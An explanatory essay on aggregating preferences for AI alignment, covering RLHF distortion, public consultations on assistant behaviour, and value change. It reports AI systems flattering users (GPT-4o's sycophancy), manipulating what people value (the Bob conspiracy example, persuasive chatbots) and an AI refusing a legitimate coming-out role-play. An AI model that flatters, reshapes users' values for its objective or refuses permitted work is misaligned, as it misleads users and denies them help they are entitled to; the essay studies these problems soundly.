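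No method can always reach 1, even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. One special answer has a value of 1 for 9% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a value of 0.04 for the remaining 91% and 0 for the 9%. The 9% nearly always pick the special answer, while the 91% lean only slightly against it, so every answer wins about half of its comparisons. The special answer's average value is about two and a half times that of any other, but it looks the same as the rest in the pooled data.

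Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. As people more reliably pick what is better for them, their choices give less information about how much better it is.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. If training can move the model any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when β is 5, and for large β it is at least roughly β. In practice, developers keep the model close to its starting point. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain ways. This happens because the scores best fit the answers that raters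 compare most often, and can misrank the answers that the model gives.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does reach the minimum distortion. Instead of using scores, it trains a model to produce answers that hold up in direct comparison with those of any rival model. This is a good reason to study it, but it doesn't prove that today's assistants serve people several times worse than they could, because distortion describes the worst case and nobody has shown that real users resemble it. Distortion also measures only the average, so a method with a perfect distortion of 1 might still serve some people very badly.

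Collecting slightly more information may help as much as changing the method. With only one comparison from each person, a developer can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these cases apart, provided the developer records which comparisons came from the same person. The time someone takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

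### Aggregating by impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose measuring a model's effects on each person instead of using a single score. They describe each answer by a list of features and estimate how much a person values each feature from that person's past choices. A model's impact is how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver than picking between two answers at random would. Combining this impact with a person's values gives that person's gain, $U_n$, which is negative if the model serves them worse than random picking would.

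A designer can then maximise the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, *b*:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_n w_nU_n \quad \text{subject to } U_n \geq b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

The solution is the same as that of an ordinary weighted sum with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. This resembles giving priority to the worse off, but it protects people who lose from the model, even if they are otherwise rich and happy. Setting the minimum at zero has the advantage of requiring no comparison between people, since it compares each person's result only with what chance would have given them. Choosing the best model that meets the minimum still requires such comparisons.

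The researchers tested this on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Maximising the total and RLHF both left some people worse off than chance. Setting a minimum kept everyone from falling below it, but the average gain shrank as the minimum rose. Most of that reduction came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences.

"Impact" is too strong a word for what this test measured. The gains are estimates of how well a model's answers match people's earlier choices, and nobody checked how anyone's life went afterwards. The method also assumes that a fixed list of features captures what people care about and that the designer knows what users will ask. But the formula would work with other measures of benefit, so a designer with trial results on loneliness could in principle require a minimum reduction in loneliness.

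Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model trained with ordinary RLHF has the same impact as one that answers each question by picking a rater at random and doing what that rater would do. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person gets, but RLHF weights groups by their share of the ratings. A group that supplies 5% of the ratings has 5% of the influence, and a group that supplies none has no influence.

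### Whose interests to count

About 40 contractors gave the feedback used to train OpenAI's early assistant. Collecting thumbs-up ratings widens the group, but only to users who choose to give them. Sen warns against relying on votes because people who don't take part have no direct influence, and any reasonable judgement of how a society is doing has to include the less assertive.

Many of the people an assistant affects never rate it, such as the friend who gets no apology because the assistant flattered the user. Children use assistants or grow up around people who do, but few would want a nine-year-old's ratings to decide how an assistant talks to her. People without internet access can't rate assistants, though AI may change the prices they pay and the jobs they can get. Animals can't rate assistants either, but an assistant that plans a million dinners affects how many chickens farmers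 raise. Ratings reflect this effect only to the extent that raters care about chickens.

The case for counting everyone's interests is that a loss is just as bad for someone without an account as for someone with one. Excluding people also gives a company a reason to shift harms onto them, because doing so will improve its measurements. A company does have special duties to its users, as a doctor has to her patients, and these may justify giving users extra weight. But they don't justify ignoring everyone else, just as a doctor's duties to a patient don't allow her to harm a stranger to please him.

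Designers can also count people's interests without asking them to vote. A parent or a researcher can judge what is good for a child, and a designer can survey users' friends. This works less well the harder it is to know what someone's life is like. Nobody can confidently put a hen and a human on one scale. The weight given to each animal also matters a great deal, because people kill tens of billions of farmed animals a year, and even a tiny weight for each could outweigh everything else. Still, as in Sen's example of Nero, we can judge without knowing the exact ratio that months in a cage are worse for a hen than a slightly duller lunch is for a person.

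### Preferences that may deserve no weight

We can count everyone's interests without counting everything they want. Suppose a million people would each mildly enjoy a fake, humiliating picture of a particular woman. If each gains 0.001 points and she loses 5, the total gain is 1,000 points, so adding up favours making the picture. Harsanyi later argued that preferences that come from malice, sadism or envy should be left out of the sum. A strict hedonist can't easily agree, because the million people really would enjoy the picture, and has to object to it on the basis of the wider harm such pictures do. Leaving out the malicious preferences seems the better answer, because it doesn't depend on how many people share them.

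A guaranteed minimum would protect the woman, but it might also protect the people who want the picture. Someone who mainly wants an assistant to humiliate others would fall below zero whenever the assistant refused, and the method would then give him extra weight. A designer therefore has to decide which preferences deserve protection before guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

Misinformed preferences need different treatment, because the person holding them has done nothing wrong. If someone wants help cutting off relatives he falsely believes are stalking him, a designer can set aside the request and still give full weight to his interests. But whoever decides what counts as misinformed may include opinions they merely dislike. A reasonable test is whether the person would drop the preference after learning the facts, although a designer will often have to guess.

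Rights also limit aggregation, by taking certain decisions out of the sum. In 1970 Sen showed that even a very small set of rights can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let an eager reader enjoy it. The eager reader would most like the prude to read it, and least wants it to go unread. If each person's preference settles whether they read the book themselves, then the eager reader reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the eager reader reading it, so the rankings form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the requirement to respect unanimous preferences is therefore less harmless than it looks.

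The most natural solution is to give no weight to people's preferences about what others read. An assistant follows the same principle when it answers an adult's lawful questions even though most of the public would rather it didn't. But people disagree about which matters are private, which preferences are malicious, and how much weight a child or a hen should get. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the choice of weights and minimums a question of governance but don't say who should make it. Companies currently make most of these choices, and some have begun to ask the public.

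## Asking the public what AI should do

A company can use surveys, ratings or deliberation to ask people how an assistant should behave. In a survey, people state their values, such as whether an AI should ever act like a friend. Surveys reach the most people, but respondents don't have to work out what their values would mean in practice. A company can also collect ratings, as in RLHF, but from a more varied group than 40 contractors. Raters judge something concrete, though only one set of answers at a time. In deliberation, people hear what others think before they judge, which lets them change their minds but takes more of their time.

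### Experiments before 2025

In 2016, researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The researchers reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally spared humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia. The visitors had chosen to take part and tended to be young, educated men. In 2017, a German government commission ruled out choosing between victims by age. The website hadn't let visitors choose to treat the victims equally. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that many people preferred that option when a survey offered it.

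For the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, 1,500 participants described in a survey how an AI should behave, then talked to several language models and scored their answers. The models' ranking depended partly on who scored them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The most popular rules became a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own list, and did about as well on tests of ability. Both were research models, but Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

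Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, came closer to deliberation. More than 5,000 people in Britain, divided into small groups, wrote their opinions on political questions. For each group, a language model drafted a statement it predicted the members would support, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups ended up less divided. The questions were about politics, not AI, so the answers weren't going to change how any assistant behaved.

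With funding from OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, built a "moral graph" from the views of 500 Americans. A chatbot asked them how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion, and helped each person describe the value behind their answer. Other participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The values that most people regarded as wiser ranked highest. About 89% of participants considered the result fair, even if their own value hadn't won. Members of the team later argued for this kind of approach in *Full-Stack Alignment*.

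### What people mean by "truthful"

In the survey part of PRISM, participants wrote a few sentences of instructions to an AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, later sorted these answers by which of about 50 values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter.

Most people who wanted truthfulness asked simply for facts or accuracy. Those who elaborated had different ideas of what that involved. Some wanted to see every side and decide for themselves, while others wanted the AI to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group mentioned science or processes such as peer review. Others wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness".

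Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all this. They may be right, but several of the requests are compatible. An assistant that cited its sources, set out the main disagreements and admitted when it was unsure would probably satisfy most of these people. Conflict is hard to avoid when experts agree on something that a user refuses to believe. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and considered the factually correct answers propaganda.

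People disagreed more openly about warmth. About 15% of participants mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest were undecided or mixed. Some supporters wanted empathy even though they knew it would be fake, while some opponents worried that AI would replace human relationships. Others attached conditions that a choice between two answers can't record, for example that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to. Participants were similarly split over safety restrictions, which 11% mentioned.

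The same researchers checked a sample of 50 conversations from PRISM. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Training a model on those choices would make it less accurate, even though accuracy was what participants most often said they wanted.

The study can't show how many people care about truthfulness, because the answers averaged 40 words and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. A second researcher independently sorted a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and although they had links to 75 countries, the sample covered only one country in Africa and two in South America.

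Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that models keep making things up because current training methods fail to identify what people want. A simpler explanation is that developers may know people want accuracy but not know how to achieve it, and asking the public again wouldn't help with that.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI tried to connect public opinion more directly to a product through the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English.

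The researchers had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants hadn't read. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

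OpenAI describes this as broad agreement with the Spec. But as the company acknowledges, the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore have been with preferences the model learned from earlier raters, rather than with the Spec itself.

After reviewing the proposed changes internally, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because someone could use this to target individuals on a large scale. It put off deciding whether to allow erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported. Two months later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would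 soon write erotica for verified adults, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. That matched what the participants wanted, but OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to do it regardless of their views.

Public input changed the written rules, at least slightly. It is less clear whether it changed the answers people get, because models don't always follow the rules. GPT-4o, for example, became sycophantic in April 2025 despite rules against flattery. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether its proposals reflected what they meant. Because participants judged each answer in isolation, they didn't have to weigh erotica against children's safety, or a persuasive political message against the effect of sending millions of them.

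Still, outsiders can compare one version of OpenAI's rules with the next. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification available from six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If one of them consulted the public, outsiders could not easily tell what it had done with the answers.

### Polls and interviews on a larger scale

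Anthropic has asked far more people, but about broader subjects. It first tested an automated interviewer, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals, most from the general workforce and the rest scientists and creative workers. Then, for one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to take an interview about their hopes and concerns. Anthropic counted 80,508 participants across 159 countries and 70 languages.

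That solves the language problem better than OpenAI's study did, but everyone who took part already used Claude and was willing to discuss AI with an AI. The sample left out people who had stopped using chatbots or never started, and people affected by someone else's use, such as a friend who no longer hears from a user. A sample of 80,000 doesn't correct for this, because adding more people of the same kind only makes the picture of that group more precise.

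A separate poll did include non-users. Anthropic (2026) reports an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted by the polling company YouGov in November and December 2025. When respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular choices. This is some evidence that most Americans don't want AI companionship to be a priority, though a lonely minority might want it very much, and the poll didn't measure how strongly people held each hope.

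The poll also found that 56% worried about people becoming unable to think for themselves. But only about a fifth of them said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. People who fear dependence may use AI less for that reason, or people who depend on it may not see a problem. In either case, the level of worry is a poor measure of how many people are dependent.

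Anthropic says it wants to use such findings to meet the public's hopes and concerns, but its report doesn't name any change to Claude that resulted. It would be hard to derive one, because a designer who knows that people want AI to cure cancer still doesn't know how it should talk to someone at one in the morning.

CIP's Global Dialogues involve fewer people but more interaction. Each round recruits about 1,000 people from dozens of countries, who answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. This exposes them to some other views, though much less than a discussion would. Most countries have only a handful of participants, and people without internet access can't take part. CIP doesn't develop its own assistant, so its findings can change one only if a company or government acts on them.

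### Differences between countries

These samples are more useful for finding misunderstandings than for ranking nations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a separate project, the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. Nigerians took this to mean good answers, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean answers adapted to the student. A company that asked only whether AI should be accessible would have missed this difference.

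In the PRISM answers, people from Latin America were about 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe and its neighbours were about 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. The researchers tested many values and groups without making predictions first, so some of these gaps could be due to chance, and they don't know how to explain most of them. The results therefore don't show that Brazilians, for example, want a less truthful assistant.

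General surveys of values find larger differences on moral questions. Kazeev and Phan (2026) collect examples in a position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. About 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and in some countries a majority do. Majorities in much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. Studies limited to people who read English and work online probably miss many people with these views. If companies recruited more representative samples, they might find more disagreement, including about whether some people deserve equal treatment.

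### Legitimacy and local knowledge

One of the two main arguments for consulting the public anyway is that the public knows things designers don't. A PRISM participant described wanting to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and being frustrated when the AI refused to play the parent. A designer might well have written the rule that blocked this without imagining anyone who needed an exception. One detailed complaint can reveal such a mistake, so a small, unrepresentative sample may be enough.

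The other argument is about legitimacy. How assistants behave affects many people, and some disagreements about it are over values, which experts can't settle. The people who have to live with the result therefore have a claim to help decide it, as citizens do with laws. A fair procedure may also give people who lose a reason to accept the outcome. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply this argument in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* to everyone an AI system affects, including people who don't use it. They expect that good decisions will usually require deliberation, or organisations that can represent the public, because most of the people affected aren't experts.

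They also want people to have a say at every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system at all. None of the recent exercises offered that. OpenAI asked people which of four answers was best, but ranking a system's outputs doesn't let people say they would rather not have the system. For example, the students who would have paid for TikTok to disappear couldn't have expressed that by ranking TikTok videos.

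Most of the 500 participants in the moral graph study approved of the outcome whether or not their value won. This offers some support for the claim that people will accept a fair procedure even when they lose. But the participants had a say, and the result didn't affect anyone's AI assistant. It isn't clear that the millions who weren't asked would feel the same.

Company consultations currently provide much less legitimacy than an election does. The company picks the participants and the questions, then decides which answers to act on. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. In Anthropic's poll, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Asking people for their opinions gives them little reason to trust a company more if it remains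 free to ignore them. A company could do better by letting an independent body choose the questions and by agreeing in advance either to adopt certain results or to publish its reasons for each refusal.

### Limits on what the public can decide

Kazeev and Phan argue that even a perfectly fair consultation could produce the wrong answer, because people's preferences can keep harmful institutions going. For example, where jobs go to people with connections, each person has reason to use them, but an AI that helped everyone do so would entrench a system that most of them would like to escape.

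They propose a "floor" that public preferences can't override. An assistant should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, it can adapt to local customs and to differing views on questions where neither side is objectively right, such as how much adult children owe their parents. They prefer that developers train on outcomes rather than approval, but warn that a system trained only to get people through a marathon might learn to exaggerate their chances. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint, so that no benefit can justify a lie.

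The studies support part of this argument. The users who chose the least accurate answers and the Claude users who approved of conversations that had misinformed them are examples of what Kazeev and Phan fear from ratings. But when people state their values, they mostly ask for the floor themselves. Hundreds of PRISM participants wanted truthfulness, and none asked for the opposite. The paper also distinguishes what people say they value from what they reward in the moment, so its argument works better against thumbs-up buttons than against surveys or deliberation.

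Some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through connections is common, but this describes their society, and many of them may hate the practice. Fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon say taking a bribe is never justifiable, which is better evidence of their values.

The larger problem is that the floor doesn't exclude much of what Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They object to an assistant that would suppress any mention of same-sex couples where most people disapprove of them. But an assistant could do that without saying anything false, and in some countries the law would favour it. Accuracy helps more with physical punishment, since an honest assistant would have to tell parents about the harm it can do to children. To protect gay users, though, a designer needs a principle about equal treatment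 or rights, and countries differ on whether people accept that principle. Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge of cultural bias by saying that each part of the floor is based on something other than opinion. That is a reasonable defence of accuracy, but it doesn't give designers a principle for protecting gay users.

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political messages shows that a limit can be justified without being on their list. The messages might be accurate, honest and lawful, but the danger comes from sending out so many of them. Participants who rated one message at a time could not see that danger. They might have reached the same conclusion as the company if they had discussed the question with that information, so it would have been worth asking them.

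### Recording people's reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* criticizes rankings for leaving out people's reasons, which is a particular problem when groups disagree. One group may rank free speech above moderation because it helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because abuse drives people out of the discussion. Rankings alone make this dispute look like a difference in taste, even though people can debate the reasons behind it.

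The paper argues that writing values down in plain language, as in a constitution or the Model Spec, doesn't fully solve this problem, because a word like "truthful" leaves so much open to interpretation. It proposes "thick models of value", which give values a definite structure. Such a model would record what a value is for and how it relates to others, and would distinguish lasting values from passing tastes, social pressure and addictions. The paper compares this to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. Its own comparison of methods describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

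A follow-up to OpenAI's survey partly tested whether reasons help. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) scored each answer by combining criteria that the participants had rated from −10 to 10 or written themselves, such as "warn about the legal risks". Then 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. They preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's average order about 75% of the time.

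Both results are better than the 50% expected by chance, so people's stated reasons were related to their choices. But the results don't show that reasons predict choices better than earlier rankings would have. A designer who adds up ratings of criteria is also still aggregating preferences, though more detailed ones.

The criteria are probably more valuable for what they show about disagreements. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some participants wanted the assistant to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted it to keep a neutral tone, without scolding or applauding. An assistant could partly satisfy both groups by calmly challenging the stereotype. But for an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted the Islamic context, and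 no answer can fully satisfy both.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, with up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. These short lists predicted the crowd's average order as well as the full lists did (76% compared with 75%). However, they warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

The moral graph goes further by asking people which values are wiser, and so comes closer to a thick model. But someone has to decide what counts as a value before the chatbot can help people describe one, and *Full-Stack Alignment* criticises attempts to repair preferences because they rely on this kind of outside standard. The paper is at least open about needing one, so others can dispute it.

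They also expect reasons to carry over to new situations better than rankings do. If people dislike a chatbot that imitates a friend because they fear it will replace real friends, a designer can work out what they would probably think of a robot that does the same. Hitzig and colleagues tested new answers, but only to requests for which they already had criteria. A better test would be to take the reasons people gave about one technology, use them to predict those people's views of a newer one they had never considered, and then ask them.

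## What future people will value, and who can speak for them

Researchers can test a prediction about what people today will think of a new technology by asking them. They can't do this with people who will be born in 2080, and it would be rash to assume that those people will share today's values. In 1959, two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum rejected letting women vote in national elections, but in 1971 about two-thirds approved it. Aristotle defended slavery, which many societies practised for thousands of years and hardly anyone defends now.

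### How far values have moved

The General Social Survey's *homosex* table lists Americans' answers since 1973 to the same moral question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. Demo Memo's *Not Wrong at All* (2022) gives the percentages.

| Year | Not wrong at all | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | 11% | 73% |
| 1990 | 13% | 76% |
| 2000 | 29% | 59% |
| 2010 | 43% | 46% |
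| 2021 | 61% | 27% |

A forecaster in 1990 who extended the trend since 1973 would have predicted that about 17% of Americans would answer "not wrong at all" in 2021, but 61% did.

Extending the later trend would also have given a wrong forecast. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. At that pace it would have reached about 78% by 2026, but in May of that year it was 65%. Most of the decline came from Republicans, whose support fell from 55% to 37% in about four years. One generation replacing another is too slow to explain that drop, so many people must have changed their minds or their party.

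Other countries haven't followed the American path. The Overcoming Bias blog post *World Value Drift* summarises a study of 40 questions from the World Values Survey. The study found that values across 76 countries moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, and that whether homosexuality is justifiable was among the questions on which they diverged most. So there is no single global trend to extend into the future.

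### Moral progress

Most people who accept gay relationships think that American attitudes improved after 1990, rather than merely changed. Majority opinion can't make this true, because the majority in 1990 disapproved of gay relationships. The passage of time can't make it true either, because then the recent fall in support would also count as progress.

It seems more promising to ask how people came to change their minds. NORC's *Acceptance for Gay and Lesbian People Grows in the US* compares surveys from 1985 and 2024. In 1985, one in four Americans reported knowing a gay or lesbian person, and 64% said they would be very upset if their child were gay. By 2024, most people knew someone gay, and 14% said they would be very upset. If people lost their fear of gay people because they had met some, that is a reason to trust the change. But growing acceptance could also explain why more people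 know someone gay, because gay people are more likely to come out when fewer people object.

Researchers face the same question when they judge conversations with AI. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues told their classifier not to count a change of values as distortion if the user had reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that it authentically represented their own values. They also made an exception for people who changed their minds after the AI corrected a factual mistake. An outsider can check whether the correction was accurate. Feeling that a value is authentically one's own is much weaker evidence, because people will also feel this after a skilled manipulator has won them over.

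Some philosophers doubt that there are moral truths. They can still distinguish good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones, but they may say that "progress" only means movement towards values we already hold. On that view, people in 2080 could disapprove of our values and be no more right or wrong than we are when we judge the values of 1990. A designer can see that some ways of changing people's values deserve more suspicion than others without settling this dispute.

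### When a product changes what people want

Suppose a companion app gradually persuades its users that human friendship is overrated, and five years later they say they are glad they found the app. Their approval isn't evidence that the change was good for them, because a persuasive enough app would have gained their approval whether the change was good or bad.

Two studies make this plausible. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to warm models became more inclined to seek AI companionship. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment on moral judgements. The researchers tried to make some participants' judgements stricter and others' more lenient, kept a control group, and measured at three points how immoral people found certain behaviour and how much punishment they thought it deserved. Talking briefly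 to a persuasive chatbot moved people's judgements in the intended direction, and the change lasted. A rating of particular behaviour isn't quite the same as a lasting standard, and most products aren't designed to change anyone's morals. But a product can influence its users for years, and the company that makes it may profit from the change.

Preferences can also adapt to circumstances without anyone trying to change them. The philosopher Jon Elster called his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we judge by the fox's preferences, keeping the grapes from him doesn't harm him. Elster distinguishes this adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, because the fox doesn't notice his preferences changing. The same process underlies Sen's worry about people who have been poor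 all their lives and say they are content.

A man who has failed to make friends after a year in a new city may decide that he never cared much for company. One way to test this is to introduce him to people he might like. If he then wants friends again, his indifference was probably an adaptation to having none. This test works less well for a generation that has grown up confiding in chatbots, because its members may have few friendships to offer each other.

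In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that nobody can test in advance. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one will probably change what she cares about. She can't yet judge the outcome by the values she would have afterwards, and it isn't obvious that her present values should decide. Critics reply that she can ask parents or read surveys of them. Paul doubts that other people's answers can tell her what the experience would be like for her. That seems right, though their answers may still be of some use. A society deciding whether to give every child an AI companion can't consult people who have had the experience, because no generation has grown up with one.

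### Whose standpoint should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Let θ stand for everything that affects how a person judges things, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences, and let $R_\theta(a)$ be the value someone in state θ places on an action *a*. An AI's action can change θ, and therefore the standard the person will use to judge its next action.

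In their main example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his original state. Suppose the AI chooses once a day and shows him conspiracy theories three days in a row.

| Standard used to judge all three days | Total value | What Bob wants by this standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values before | −300 | Never to see the material, even if he becomes a believer |
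| Values after | +300 | Always to see it, even if he stops believing |

The facts are the same in both rows. A third possibility is to judge each day by the values Bob has that day:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t) = -100 + 100 + 100 = 100$$

This goal gives the AI a reason to convert Bob, because he hates only the first day and enjoys the rest. The goal still sounds fair, since Bob has to live through each day. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same goal. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person can have one of two sets of preferences and can't change back after switching. If the person is easier to satisfy on average after the switch, an AI with this goal will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead.

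Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influences are legitimate. Bob's original values seem like the ones that should count, because the AI has corrupted the later ones. But if the AI gets him to exercise instead, and he hates it until he is fit and then loves it, most people would side with the later Bob, even though the numbers could be exactly the same.

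They compare eight rules for choosing a standard and find faults in all of them. Judging everything by a person's original values can trap people in those values. For example, a therapy chatbot might encourage a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when he signed up. This rule can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it.

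Judging an AI's actions by the values a person ends up with gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate that person. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Another rule is to use the values the person would have developed without the AI. This makes sense for one adult over a few months, although it rules out improvements that only the AI could produce. It helps much less with a child born in 2050. AI will probably have influenced her parents, teachers and language, so nobody can say what she would have valued without it.

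The most cautious rule allows an AI to act only if every set of values the person might come to have would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\text{value}_\theta(\text{acting}) \geq \text{value}_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \text{ for every } \theta$$

In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. A rule this strict could also stop a teacher from changing a pupil's mind about anything important.

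Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably well without a theory of changing selves. Teachers and friends do, but their influence is limited and a child has several of each. One assistant might influence hundreds of millions of people in the same direction at once, so it should probably be held to a higher standard.

Two later proposals suggest what a higher standard might involve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how much a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and at each step. The limits would depend on context, so a tutoring program might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. This would restrain an app that changed people quickly, but it requires some way to tell which changes the app caused, and limiting only the size of a change treats losing a prejudice the same as acquiring one.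 *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the more its makers should have to provide beyond evidence that people use it, including disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. These three are more useful than the paper's other suggestion, asking people whether they endorse the change on reflection, because a persuasive system can shape their reflections too. The measures of well-being would also have to include things like health and friendships, because people rate their satisfaction by standards that the system may have changed.

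### Judging by improved values

If neither the earlier nor the later values can be trusted, perhaps better-informed ones can. Full-information theories, a version of which the philosopher Peter Railton defended in the 1980s, hold that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. These theories handle simple mistakes well. For example, someone who wants to drink from a glass because she doesn't know it contains petrol wouldn't want to if she knew.

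An idealised adviser would struggle to compare whole lives, such as a monk's and a trader's, because they would need to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel objected in the 1990s that some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives, such as the life of someone who grows up in an isolated religious community. An adviser who has experienced every kind of life can't also know what it is like to have experienced only that one. The adviser might also be so unlike the person being advised that it isn't clear why the adviser's wishes should matter.

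In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they didn't. The American surveys show why this is appealing. An AI that had locked in the majority view of 1990 would have entrenched hostility to gay people, and the majority view of 2026 presumably contains mistakes too.

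Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as one that picks a single privileged standard, and object that picking it already requires a value judgement. For example, someone has to decide how much weight to give to knowing more and how much to being the person one wishes to be, since a fanatic may wish to be more fanatical.

There may also be no single answer to what a person would want after learning more. Someone who spends a year among monks and then a year among economists could end up with different values from someone who does the reverse, even if both learn the same things. Yudkowsky has the AI hold back where idealised people would disagree, but if they disagreed about most things, the AI would have little to do. The divergence in the World Values Survey is weak evidence that they would, because its respondents were not idealised.

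The most serious practical problem is that nobody could check the answer. Suppose an AI reports that our wiser selves would want to end private friendships. We couldn't tell whether this was a bug or an insight we aren't yet wise enough to appreciate. The extrapolation adds nothing if we accept only conclusions we already agree with, but accepting all its conclusions means trusting the AI completely on the question where errors matter most. Researchers could test a small part of the method by giving a model only texts from before 1990 and asking it to predict the moral views of 2020. That would show whether the model could forecast changes in values, but not whether it could recognise improvements.

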